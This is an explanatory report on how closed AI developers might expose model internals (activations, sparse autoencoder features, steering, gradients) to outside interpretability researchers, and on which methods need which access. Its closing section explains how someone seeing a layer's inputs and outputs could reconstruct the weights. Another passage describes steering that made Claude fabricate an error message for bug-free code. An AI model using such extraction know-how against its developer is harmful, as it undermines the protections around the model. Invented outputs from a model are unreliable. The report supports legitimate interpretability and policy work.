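# Research APIs for the internals of closed AI models: activations, features and steering

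## What are model internals, and what do commercial APIs return?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text over the internet and get text back. To produce that text, the model computes many numbers that the customer never sees. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their answers, need to read those numbers and often to change them. An internals API would let them do both remotely while the developer keeps the model itself.

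"The model itself" here means its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a researcher with enough hardware can run it and look inside without asking permission. Only the developer holds a closed model's weights, so outside researchers have to use the model through a service and see only what the developer chooses to return.

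### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. An example prompt is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token, which makes seven. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors are the start of the residual stream: one running vector per token, which every layer of the model takes in and adds to. Each layer adds twice. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "San" can pick up something from "Golden Gate Bridge". Its feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. If x is a token's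 vector on entering a layer, the layer computes:

```
x_mid  = x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)
```

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there were only three candidates, "Francisco" with a logit of 4, "Diego" with 2 and "Jose" with 1, the exponentials would be about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities about 84%, 11% and 4%. The service picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again to get the next one.

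An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so seven tokens produce 7 × 32 × 4,096 = 917,504 numbers in the residual stream alone. All of these numbers depend on the prompt.

A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if an activation or an input changed slightly. If the gradient of the "Francisco" logit with respect to one number in an activation is 0.5, raising that number by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. To compute gradients, software runs the prompt through the model, then works backward through the layers from the chosen output. A service that only generates text doesn't need this backward pass.

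### What the API sends back

The customer gets the sampled text and, from some models, a few of the probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option to return the logarithm of each output token's probability (−0.17 for "Francisco" above) and those of up to five likely alternatives. The documentation of OpenAI's Java library, under *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, puts the limit at the 20 most likely tokens. LangChain, a software framework that connects to many providers, gives a range of 1 to 20 for Google's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepts the option only when the user switches off its reasoning.

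| Quantity | Where it sits | Does an ordinary commercial API return it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the developer's servers, the same for every prompt | No |
| Activations | Inside each layer, while a prompt runs | No |
| Gradients | Nowhere, until someone runs the model backwards | No |
| Logits | After the last layer | Up to about 20 log probabilities per token, on some models |
| Sampled text | At the end | Yes |

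The menu of OpenAI's API documentation, on the page *Create chat completion*, lists text generation, embeddings, fine-tuning and moderation, but not activations, gradients or steering. Embeddings and fine-tuning come close to the internals. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text, but OpenAI lists embeddings under specialised models, and they don't show the activations inside the model that writes the answers. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using examples that the customer uploads, but the customer sees neither the gradients nor the new weights. Researchers call access to outputs alone black-box, access to some internals grey-box, and access to everything, including gradients and fine-tuning, white-box.

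### Sparse autoencoders and features

If a developer did return an activation, the researcher would have 4,096 numbers, and probably no single one would mean anything recognisable. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, almost at right angles to the others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set out to recover such directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

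Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. For an activation x it computes:

```
f  = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)      feature values
x' = W_d f + b_d            reconstruction
e  = x - x'                 error
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns the matrices W_e and W_d and the vectors b_e and b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction, called a feature, and the corresponding entry in f is how strongly that feature is present. Training reduces both the squared length of the error e and a penalty on the sum of the feature values. The penalty is meant to make most entries of f zero for any given token.

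Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term e.

Training gives each feature a number. People or another model then name the feature by examining the passages on which it is most active. One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. The full set of features and labels for one place in a model is called a feature dictionary, and the team describes theirs as incomplete.

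A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have two numbers and the SAE three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). Let the rows of W_e be the same three directions, b_e = (−0.5, −1.5, −1.5) and b_d = (0, 0). For x = (3, 1):

```
W_e x + b_e = (2.5, -0.5, -0.5)
f  = (2.5, 0, 0)
x' = 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0)
e  = (3, 1) - (2.5, 0) = (0.5, 1)
```

Only the first feature is active, and the SAE has missed part of the activation.

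### Two ways to steer

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The simpler form adds a vector:

```
x  →  x + a d
```

Here d is a direction and a sets the strength. The direction can be a column of W_d, but it can also be computed without an SAE. For comparison, Templeton and colleagues built some directions by averaging the activations on examples of a concept and subtracting the average on examples without it.

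The other form fixes a feature at a chosen value c. The software computes f, overwrites the one entry, rebuilds the activation and adds back the error from the original:

```
x  →  W_d f_new + b_d + e
```

Since x' + e = x, this equals x + (c − f_i) d_i, where f_i is the feature's previous value and d_i is its direction. So fixing a value is also an addition, but the amount added varies from token to token. In the toy case, we can compare adding 4 times the second feature's direction, (0, 1), with fixing that feature at 4. The first token is the one worked out above, and the second has x = (3, 3), which gives f = (2.5, 1.5, 0) and e = (0.5, 1.5).

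| Activation x | Second feature before | After adding 4 d | After fixing at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0 | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| (3, 3) | 1.5 | (3, 7) | (3, 5.5) |

Fixing the feature's value and adding a vector give the same result where the feature was absent, but addition overshoots where it was already present. The difference matters more when switching a feature off. Fixing it at 0 removes 1.5 d from the second token and leaves the first unchanged, whereas adding −1.5 d to every token would clear the feature from the second but push the first to (3, −0.5). Without the error term, the second token would end up at (2.5, 4), and the intervention would also have deleted whatever the SAE failed to capture.

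To add a vector, the server needs only the vector and a layer number, but to fix a feature's value it has to hold the SAE and run it on every token. Both forms are in use. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, added feature directions in its main results, while Anthropic's teams have mostly fixed values.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic measured those values in multiples of a feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data, and typically tried settings between −10 and 10. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum led Claude to describe itself as the bridge. With a feature for errors in code set to 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message for code that had no bug. Settings around 100 produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

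In May 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic said it had not added instructions to the prompt or fine-tuned the model. Visitors could talk to this version, but they couldn't choose which feature was changed.

### Why developers keep the weights

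Anyone who holds the weights can do everything described so far. They can save any activation, compute gradients, train an SAE and steer with any vector. The main obstacle is size. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) estimates that running a trillion-parameter model efficiently takes several terabytes of memory, and says that models beyond about 100 billion parameters are in practice out of reach for most academics even when the weights are public.

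Developers give two kinds of reasons for declining to release a model's weights. Templeton and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and they left its size out of their paper for the same reasons. The competitive concern is that a rival could run the model or build on it. The safety concern is that a release is permanent. Bau gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to undo the damage because so many copies existed.

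Withholding part of a model does not obviously prevent misuse. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users could find substitutes for the missing code online. Shevlane thinks no amount of information about such a system would enable only its good uses. Recipients can also pass on what they receive, and they can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

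All of this concerns the weights, or something close to them. Whether a developer can safely show a researcher one activation, or ten million, is a separate question. Refusing also has a drawback, because outsiders need to study a model in depth to check its developer's safety claims.

Shevlane argued that a model is a tool as well as information, so a developer can let people use it without releasing it. He called this structured access, a controlled interaction that prevents harmful use and stops users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020 instead of releasing it. OpenAI could set rules, monitor how people used the model and cut off those who broke the rules.

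Shevlane acknowledged that this approach, on its own, leaves developers to decide who may study their models. He suggested that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside interpretability researchers, or that an independent body could set the terms.

GPT-3's interface handled text, and Shevlane wanted it to give researchers deeper access to the model. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the chapter, poses the problem an internals API has to solve, which is how much of a model's internal functioning a developer can expose without letting an attacker steal the model. The chapter leaves open whether researchers could study individual neurons or only coarser things, such as the activations of whole layers. It describes two possible arrangements. In one, the researcher uploads an analysis program, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the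 results. In the other, approved researchers get deeper access through the interface and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The chapter predates the SAE work on Claude by two years, so it does not cover an option that labelled features later made possible, in which a developer could let a researcher turn a feature up or down by name without sending out its vector.

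## Which operations does each interpretability method need?

A researcher who holds a model's weights can perform any operation on it, but no single interpretability method needs every operation. Fitting a classifier on activations only requires the server to return some vectors, while tracing a computation from the prompt to the answer also requires a backward pass. A developer deciding what to offer has to know which methods each added operation would make possible.

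Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, present a software library for experiments on model internals and a service that runs these experiments on open-weight models. They observe that such experiments share a pattern, in which the researcher inserts code between the steps of the network. The code may inspect activations, change them, collect gradients, modify weights or train small additional networks. Sorting these by what the server has to do gives six access operations, roughly from least to most demanding:

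1. **Read an activation at one layer.** The server copies out a vector while it processes the prompt.
2. **Read activations at all layers.** The computation is the same, but the server sends far more data.
3. **Add or replace an activation.** The server changes a vector partway through and computes the remaining layers from the changed value.
4. **Return a gradient.** The server works backward from a chosen output, so it has to keep intermediate results that it would otherwise discard.
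5. **Use weight-derived quantities.** The researcher receives, or asks the server to apply, something that comes from the weights themselves, such as the matrix that turns the last activation into logits.
6. **Train on the model.** The weights change, so the server has to keep a separate version for the researcher.

Software for serving models to many customers often supports none of these operations. Ko and Chen (2026), at IBM Research, describe this limit in vLLM, a major open-source serving library, and offer a plug-in for reading attention patterns and steering activations. Another plug-in, *vllm-lens*, lets a researcher send steering vectors and request the residual stream at chosen layers, which comes back with the text. The first three operations are thus fairly small additions to the kind of software that providers already run.

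### Methods that start from reading

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. Suppose a researcher wants to detect false statements. They run a few thousand labelled statements through the model, save the activation x at the last token of each, and fit a vector w and a number b in:

```
p = sigmoid(w · x + b)
```

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting pushes p towards 1 for false statements and 0 for true ones. Once the activations are saved, the researcher can do the rest on a laptop. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys what outside evaluators could do with different levels of access. One example is a set of probes that use a model's activations to measure how often it hallucinates.

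A probe reads one layer, but researchers rarely know in advance which layer is best, so they tend to try several. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the activation along w and see whether the answer changes, which requires the third operation.

The logit lens shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It applies the model's usual rescaling to that layer's activations, then multiplies them by the unembedding matrix, which normally produces the logits after the last layer. For example, ignoring the rescaling, suppose activations have two numbers and the matrix has the row (1, 0) for "Francisco" and (0, 1) for "Diego". An activation of (1, 2) halfway through the model puts "Diego" ahead, and an activation of (4, 2) at the end puts "Francisco"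 ahead.

The researcher needs activations from many layers and the unembedding matrix. For a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix contains about a billion weights. A developer unwilling to share them could multiply the activations by the matrix on the server and return the top few tokens for each layer.

Training an SAE only requires reading activations at one layer, but it requires doing so for millions or billions of tokens. The gradients run through the small SAE, not the language model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses up to 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and reaches some of its main results with about 50 million. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a public collection of SAEs for the same family of models. Its SAEs with about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B were trained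 on 4 billion tokens each, and those with about a million features on 16 billion.

Researchers also test how much of the model's behaviour an SAE preserves. They often do this by replacing the activation x with the reconstruction x' while the model runs and measuring how much worse its predictions become. An outsider could train an SAE with read access alone, but would need the third operation to run this test.

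### Steering and activation patching

A contrastive steering vector comes from two sets of prompts, for example polite and rude versions of the same requests. The researcher reads the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

```
d = mean(x on polite prompts) − mean(x on rude prompts)
```

The server then adds a multiple of d at the same layer while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues built some of their comparison directions for Claude in this way. The researcher has to find a suitable layer and strength by trial and error, generating new text each time. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16 KB, which is small enough to send with every request.

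Activation patching tests what an activation causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with two prompts for GPT-2 Small, an early open-weight model from OpenAI. The "clean" prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The "corrupted" prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation is "John". The experiment has four steps:

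1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt up to a chosen layer.
3. At one token, replace the activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Let the model finish, and measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

If the patch moves the answer from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carries information about who gave the bag. The researcher repeats this for every layer and token. In GPT-2 Small's early layers, the information is at the name just before "gave", the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last token. The experiment can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because both prompts call for one.

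The logit difference equals the difference between the two log probabilities, since softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum. The log probabilities that some commercial APIs already return would therefore be enough to measure it, as long as both names are among the 20 or so tokens reported. The missing operation is replacing activations while the model runs.

Each patch requires a full run of the model. For a prompt of 15 tokens and a model of 80 layers, patching the residual stream at every layer and token takes 1,200 runs. Patching smaller components takes many more, because each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel and thousands of feed-forward neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

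### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. The idea is that if a patch makes a small change to an activation a, its effect on the measured output M should be about the size of the change times the gradient:

```
effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · (gradient of M with respect to a, on the corrupted run)
```

The server runs the model forward on each prompt and backward once on the corrupted one, which gives an estimate for every activation at once. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes. For every attention head in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, he estimates that real patching would take about 30,000 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues apply the formula in the other direction, estimating the effect of patching noise into the clean run and taking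 the gradient there, but the operations are the same. The researcher reads activations at all layers and requests gradients, without changing any activations.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line, which it doesn't. Take an activation with a single number, 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and let M(a) = a²:

```
true effect:    M(3) − M(1) = 9 − 1 = 8
gradient at 1:  2a = 2
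estimate:       (3 − 1) × 2 = 4
```

The estimate is half the true effect. It can also miss an effect altogether. If M is 0 for all a below 2 and a − 2 above that, the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero, even though the patch raises M from 0 to 1.

Kramár and colleagues found this kind of false negative in practice when an attention weight is so close to its limit that small changes barely move it. Another kind arises when an activation has two effects that almost cancel, because a small error in one can then make the estimate far too small. An interface that returned only the gradient at the residual stream would support neither of the researchers' remedies. One recomputes the attention weights from the underlying query and key vectors. The other repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, so an 80-layer model needs 80 further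 passes.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model and on which part the researcher patches. Nanda found them decent for single attention heads but bad for whole residual streams. This matters for API design because providers are most likely to expose the residual stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and true effects for the connections between components and finds only a weak relation (R² = 0.27), with estimates typically about twice the true effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests the method on models that control robots and finds no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one of them, π0.5.

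In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the layers after the patch, which respond nonlinearly to the change. They add a correction, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the toy case, the second derivative of a² is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, and the corrected estimate is exactly 8. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, dividing the correction into five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

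They compute δᵀHδ by differentiating the gradient in one more backward pass, which an ordinary gradient call wouldn't allow. With both the third and fourth operations, a researcher could approximate δᵀHδ by requesting the gradient twice, the second time after adding a small multiple of δ to the activation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also combines the two operations. It actually patches a few components and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. In its GPT-2 experiment, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

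With gradients alone, an outside researcher can quickly pick candidates, but needs activation patching to confirm them. Nanda recommends doing the two in that order, as do Kramár and colleagues.

### Attribution graphs

Patching shows which parts of a model matter, but not what they represent. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines features with gradients to draw a graph of the steps behind one answer. In its example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying the first letter of each word, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG".

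The work begins with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that covers the whole model. Instead of rewriting an activation, a transcoder predicts what the feed-forward part will add, given what goes into it:

```
f_l = JumpReLU(W_l x_l)                              features at layer l
y_l ≈ V_1,l f_1 + V_2,l f_2 + ... + V_l,l f_l        feed-forward output at layer l
```

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The transcoder learns the matrices W and V. Features from earlier layers can contribute to the output of later layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, and the largest training run used about 16 billion tokens.

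For a given prompt, the team then replaces the feed-forward layers with the features, adds back the reconstruction errors, and freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones. With these frozen, each feature has a linear effect on the inputs of later features, so a gradient gives the exact effect. The strength of a connection is the value of the earlier feature times the gradient of the later feature's input with respect to it. For example, a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 give a strength of 1. All the connections into a feature add up to its input.

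The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the team prunes it, typically to a tenth of its nodes. This reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

An outsider who wanted to do this through an API would need almost every operation on the list. Training the transcoder requires the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs at every layer. Computing the connections requires a backward pass that treats the attention patterns, the feed-forward parts and the rescaling factors as fixed. Connections from the prompt and to the answer also require model weights, namely the token vectors and the unembedding matrix. Since the transcoder may work differently from the model it imitates, the team checks each graph by changing features in the real model and observing the effects. The results broadly matched the graphs' predictions, but the predictions were much less accurate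 many layers after the change.

*circuit-tracer*, a public program for making such graphs, needs a model and transcoders already trained for it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced its release for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model could train the transcoders itself, which would spare outsiders the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

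Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each computed by multiplying an activation by a weight matrix. To divide the score among pairs of features, either the researcher or the server has to multiply the features by those matrices.

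### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developer didn't intend, and comparing the new version with the original may reveal how. Tlaie and Farrell propose comparing fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning, which can mostly be done from outputs. A researcher with access to internals can also run the same text through both versions and subtract the activations. This usually works because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so the numbers in their activations still correspond. If many activations have shifted in the same direction, that direction is a clue to what the training did. The researcher can test this by removing the direction from the new version and checking whether the old behaviour returns.

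Researchers can start by reading a single layer, but the provider has to serve both versions of the model. Researchers need to train the model only if they want to make the second version themselves, which customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can already do.

### Methods against operations

In the table, "check" marks an operation that a researcher would want for testing the result but that isn't part of the method.

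| Method | Read one layer | Read all layers | Add or replace | Gradient | Weight-derived | Train on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | To choose a layer | Check | No | No | No |
| Logit lens | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unembedding matrix | No |
| Contrastive steering vector | Yes | To choose a layer | Yes | No | No | No |
| SAE training | Yes, very often | No | Check | No | No | No |
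| Activation patching | Yes | Yes, to trace a path | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attribution patching | Yes | Yes | Check | Yes | No | No |
| Attribution graph | Yes | Yes, very often | Check | Yes, with parts frozen | Token vectors, unembedding matrix | No |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Yes, in both versions | Optional | Check | No | No | Only to make the second version |

Earlier tables are coarser. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give all of mechanistic interpretability a single row and mark it as possible only for someone who has the weights or can run any process on the model without copying the weights. According to the table above, probes and SAE training need far less access. Tlaie and Farrell understate what attribution patching needs by placing it among the methods that work with information about single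 layers. It doesn't need full access to the model, as they recognize, but it does need gradients.

### Would one layer be enough?

In 2025, some AI safety researchers argued that reading the residual stream and adding to it, even at a single layer, would support most interpretability work on the most capable models. A related argument was that researchers have largely stopped patching attention heads and now work almost entirely with the residual stream. If these arguments are right, a developer could meet most researchers' needs with a very small interface.

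A patch changes only one layer at a time, so researchers can work through the whole model if they can choose the layer in each request. The server doesn't need a separate replace operation. After reading both runs, the researcher can add a_clean − a_corrupted at the chosen token, which turns the corrupted activation into the clean one. Comparing probes across 80 layers would take 80 rounds of requests, which is tedious but possible.

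If the provider fixes the layer, the researcher loses much more. In Nanda's example, the last token doesn't receive the information about the names until layer 7 or 8 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small. A service that exposed only layer 5 would show almost no effect at the last token. The researcher couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information or hadn't moved it there yet.

Some methods are out of reach even with a free choice of layer:

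- The logit lens, unless the provider shares the unembedding matrix or applies it.
- Attribution patching, for lack of gradients.
- Attribution graphs, for lack of gradients and of the feed-forward outputs. The residual stream before and after a layer reveals only the sum of what attention and the feed-forward part added.
- Patching of single heads and neurons, and the analysis of attention patterns.
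- Any experiment in which the researcher fine-tunes the model.

Probes, steering vectors, SAEs, single-layer comparisons of two model versions, and natural language autoencoders (which turn an activation into a written description) all remain.

It is hard to say whether that amounts to "most" of the field without a count of papers by operation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers, but they looked at which models the papers studied, not which operations they used. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) gives a small sample of practice. It describes the software that runs all the live work of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, and names five uses: reading activations, steering, natural language autoencoders, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens. Single-layer access would cover reading, steering and the autoencoders. Circuit tracing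 needs the gradients described above, and the Jacobian lens is named after a matrix of derivatives.

Research on the other methods continues too. Neuronpedia also hosts replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, and three of the papers on attribution patching above date from 2026. The claim seems about right for work that detects or changes something in a model, such as a probe for deception or a vector that makes the model more cautious, but it fails for work on how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, which uses methods that follow a computation across layers.

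### Data volumes

Even where reading is the only operation, the amount of data can decide who has to do the computing. Take a model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and 2 bytes per number. One token produces:

```
one layer:    8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, about 16 KB
all layers:   80 × 16,384 = 1,310,720 bytes, about 1.31 MB
```

The token itself is only about four bytes of English text. The table below gives calculations for some typical jobs on this model. The download times assume 60 MB per second, roughly the network speed when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested their service.

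| Job | Layers | Data | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt of 1,000 tokens | 80 | 1.3 GB | 22 seconds |
| Probe on 1 million activations | 1 | 16 GB | 5 minutes |
| SAE on 500 million activations | 1 | 8.2 TB | 1.6 days |
| SAE on 16 billion activations | 1 | 262 TB | 51 days |
| Transcoder on 16 billion tokens, residual stream only | 80 | 21 PB | 11 years |

For a slightly wider model, with 10,000 numbers per activation, the probe would take 20 GB and training the SAE on 500 million activations would take 10 TB. That number of activations is the upper limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, but *Gemma Scope* used 8 to 32 times as many. So 10 TB is reasonable for an academic experiment but much too low for an SAE like those the large labs train.

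Published storage figures are of the same order of magnitude. *Gemma Scope* reports that 8 billion activations from one place in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 take up about 100 TiB (110 TB). That is nearly 14 KB per activation, which implies about 4 bytes for each of the 3,584 numbers in this model's residual stream. Activations from all the places and layers that the project covered in its two smaller models took up about 17 PiB. Training a single SAE without waiting for data required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, about 18 times the network speed assumed above.

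Goodfire, an interpretability company, avoided the transfer by collecting activations where the model was running. It gathered 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model, in one night. At 16 KB each, they would take up about 49 TB.

Researchers can therefore run probes, calculate steering vectors and compare two model versions at one layer using downloaded data. They often need much less data than the table suggests. A probe that uses only the last token of each of 5,000 statements needs 82 MB. For a steering vector, the server could average the activations and return a single 16 KB vector. The logit lens also works on downloaded data if the provider supplies the unembedding matrix. A researcher with enough time and disk space could train a small SAE on downloaded data, but a large SAE or a transcoder has to be trained where the model runs.

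Steering and activation patching have to happen while the model is running, regardless of the amount of data, because the later layers must start from the changed activation. The provider can let the researcher's computer make the change mid-run, but then activations have to be sent to the researcher and back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that patching was much faster when the server made the change.

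Attribution patching is easier to split between server and client. The server has to run the backward pass, but the client can do the multiplication that follows. For a pair of 15-token prompts, the client would need to download two sets of residual-stream activations and one set of gradients, about 59 MB in total. The server would need to return only 1,200 numbers, one for each token at each layer, if it did the multiplication too.

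## How are levels of access defined?

Researchers who know which operations they need can ask for them specifically. Policy documents tend to use broader terms, such as "grey-box access" or "appropriate access", which developers and researchers can interpret very differently. Since 2023, several groups have tried to define these terms.

### Reading and changing as separate permissions

The list that comes closest to naming individual operations is also the oldest. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, set out to find the least access that outside safety researchers need to do their work. They sort access into five categories: sampling text, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta", which covers training data, related models and technical information. Inspecting and modifying break down as follows:

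| Object | Inspecting | Modifying |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Activations and attention patterns | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings and residual stream | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients | Yes | No |
| The researcher's own function, run inside the model | Yes | Yes |

Steering isn't listed separately, but adding a vector to the residual stream counts as modifying. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can have permission to modify a model's internals without permission to view them, and vice versa. For example, a researcher can set part of a model to zero and watch how its behaviour changes without seeing the original values. A researcher can also train a probe on activations that never leave the server. A developer could therefore offer steering and return only text.

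The entry for gradients would mislead anyone who built from it, because it covers the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights. One of the papers cited as an example, Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, needs gradients with respect to activations, which are much smaller. For a model with 70 billion weights, the gradient with respect to all of them takes up 140 GB at two bytes per number, while the gradient with respect to one activation of 8,192 numbers takes up 16 KB.

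### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 studied models belonging to the researchers' own organisation, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone. Interpretability papers read and changed activations slightly more often than other internals. The sample probably over-represents researchers whose organisations have their own models, because it began with publications from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them. Only one of the 18 academic papers studied a model that its authors' organisation had built.

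In interviews with 12 researchers, one said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. Another thought outsiders could do causal tracing, a form of activation patching, without seeing the activations, because the goal is a map of where the changes matter. A more pessimistic interviewee expected any such service to reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

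The report recommends that developers build "research APIs" with five features:

- information about the model, such as its size and fine-tuning
- logits and a choice of sampling algorithms
- old versions that stay available
- fine-tuning
- families of related models

It leaves out reading and changing internals, on the grounds that internals are sensitive and the methods that use them are immature. The omission is surprising because the same report found that interpretability needs the deepest access of any field it examined.

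The argument from immaturity is much weaker than it was in 2023, when one interviewee said that no interpretability technique was computationally feasible on the largest models. About seven months after the report came out, Templeton and colleagues published their features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The argument from sensitivity still has force, because Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the approximate weights. But a probe needs only a few thousand activations from one layer, which is far from comprehensive access. Their proposal for handling sensitive access would suit this case. Developers would give trusted researchers more access, limit each project to what it needs, and let an independent board decide.

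Their request for stable versions matters even more for internals than for text, because a probe or an SAE trained on one version of a model may not work on the next.

### Where grey ends and white begins

Casper and colleagues define grey-box access as limited access to a system's inner workings, such as neuron activations. In their table of auditing techniques, however, grey-box users can do only what output probabilities allow. They note that there are many levels of grey-box access and that they chose probabilities as a common example. A developer who read only the table would conclude that grey-box access excludes activations.

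Their term for running any process on a model without being able to copy its weights is "de facto white-box" access. This would be the most permissive kind of internals API. Keeping the weights on the server is not enough to protect them, though. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might be able to reconstruct weights from the products of weights and activations. Many steps inside a transformer have the form:

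```
y = W x
```

If y = Wx and x has 8,192 numbers, anyone who sees x and y for 8,192 linearly independent values of x can solve for W exactly. But a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share. How well the weights are protected depends on which quantities the interface returns, and the name of the access level doesn't specify those.

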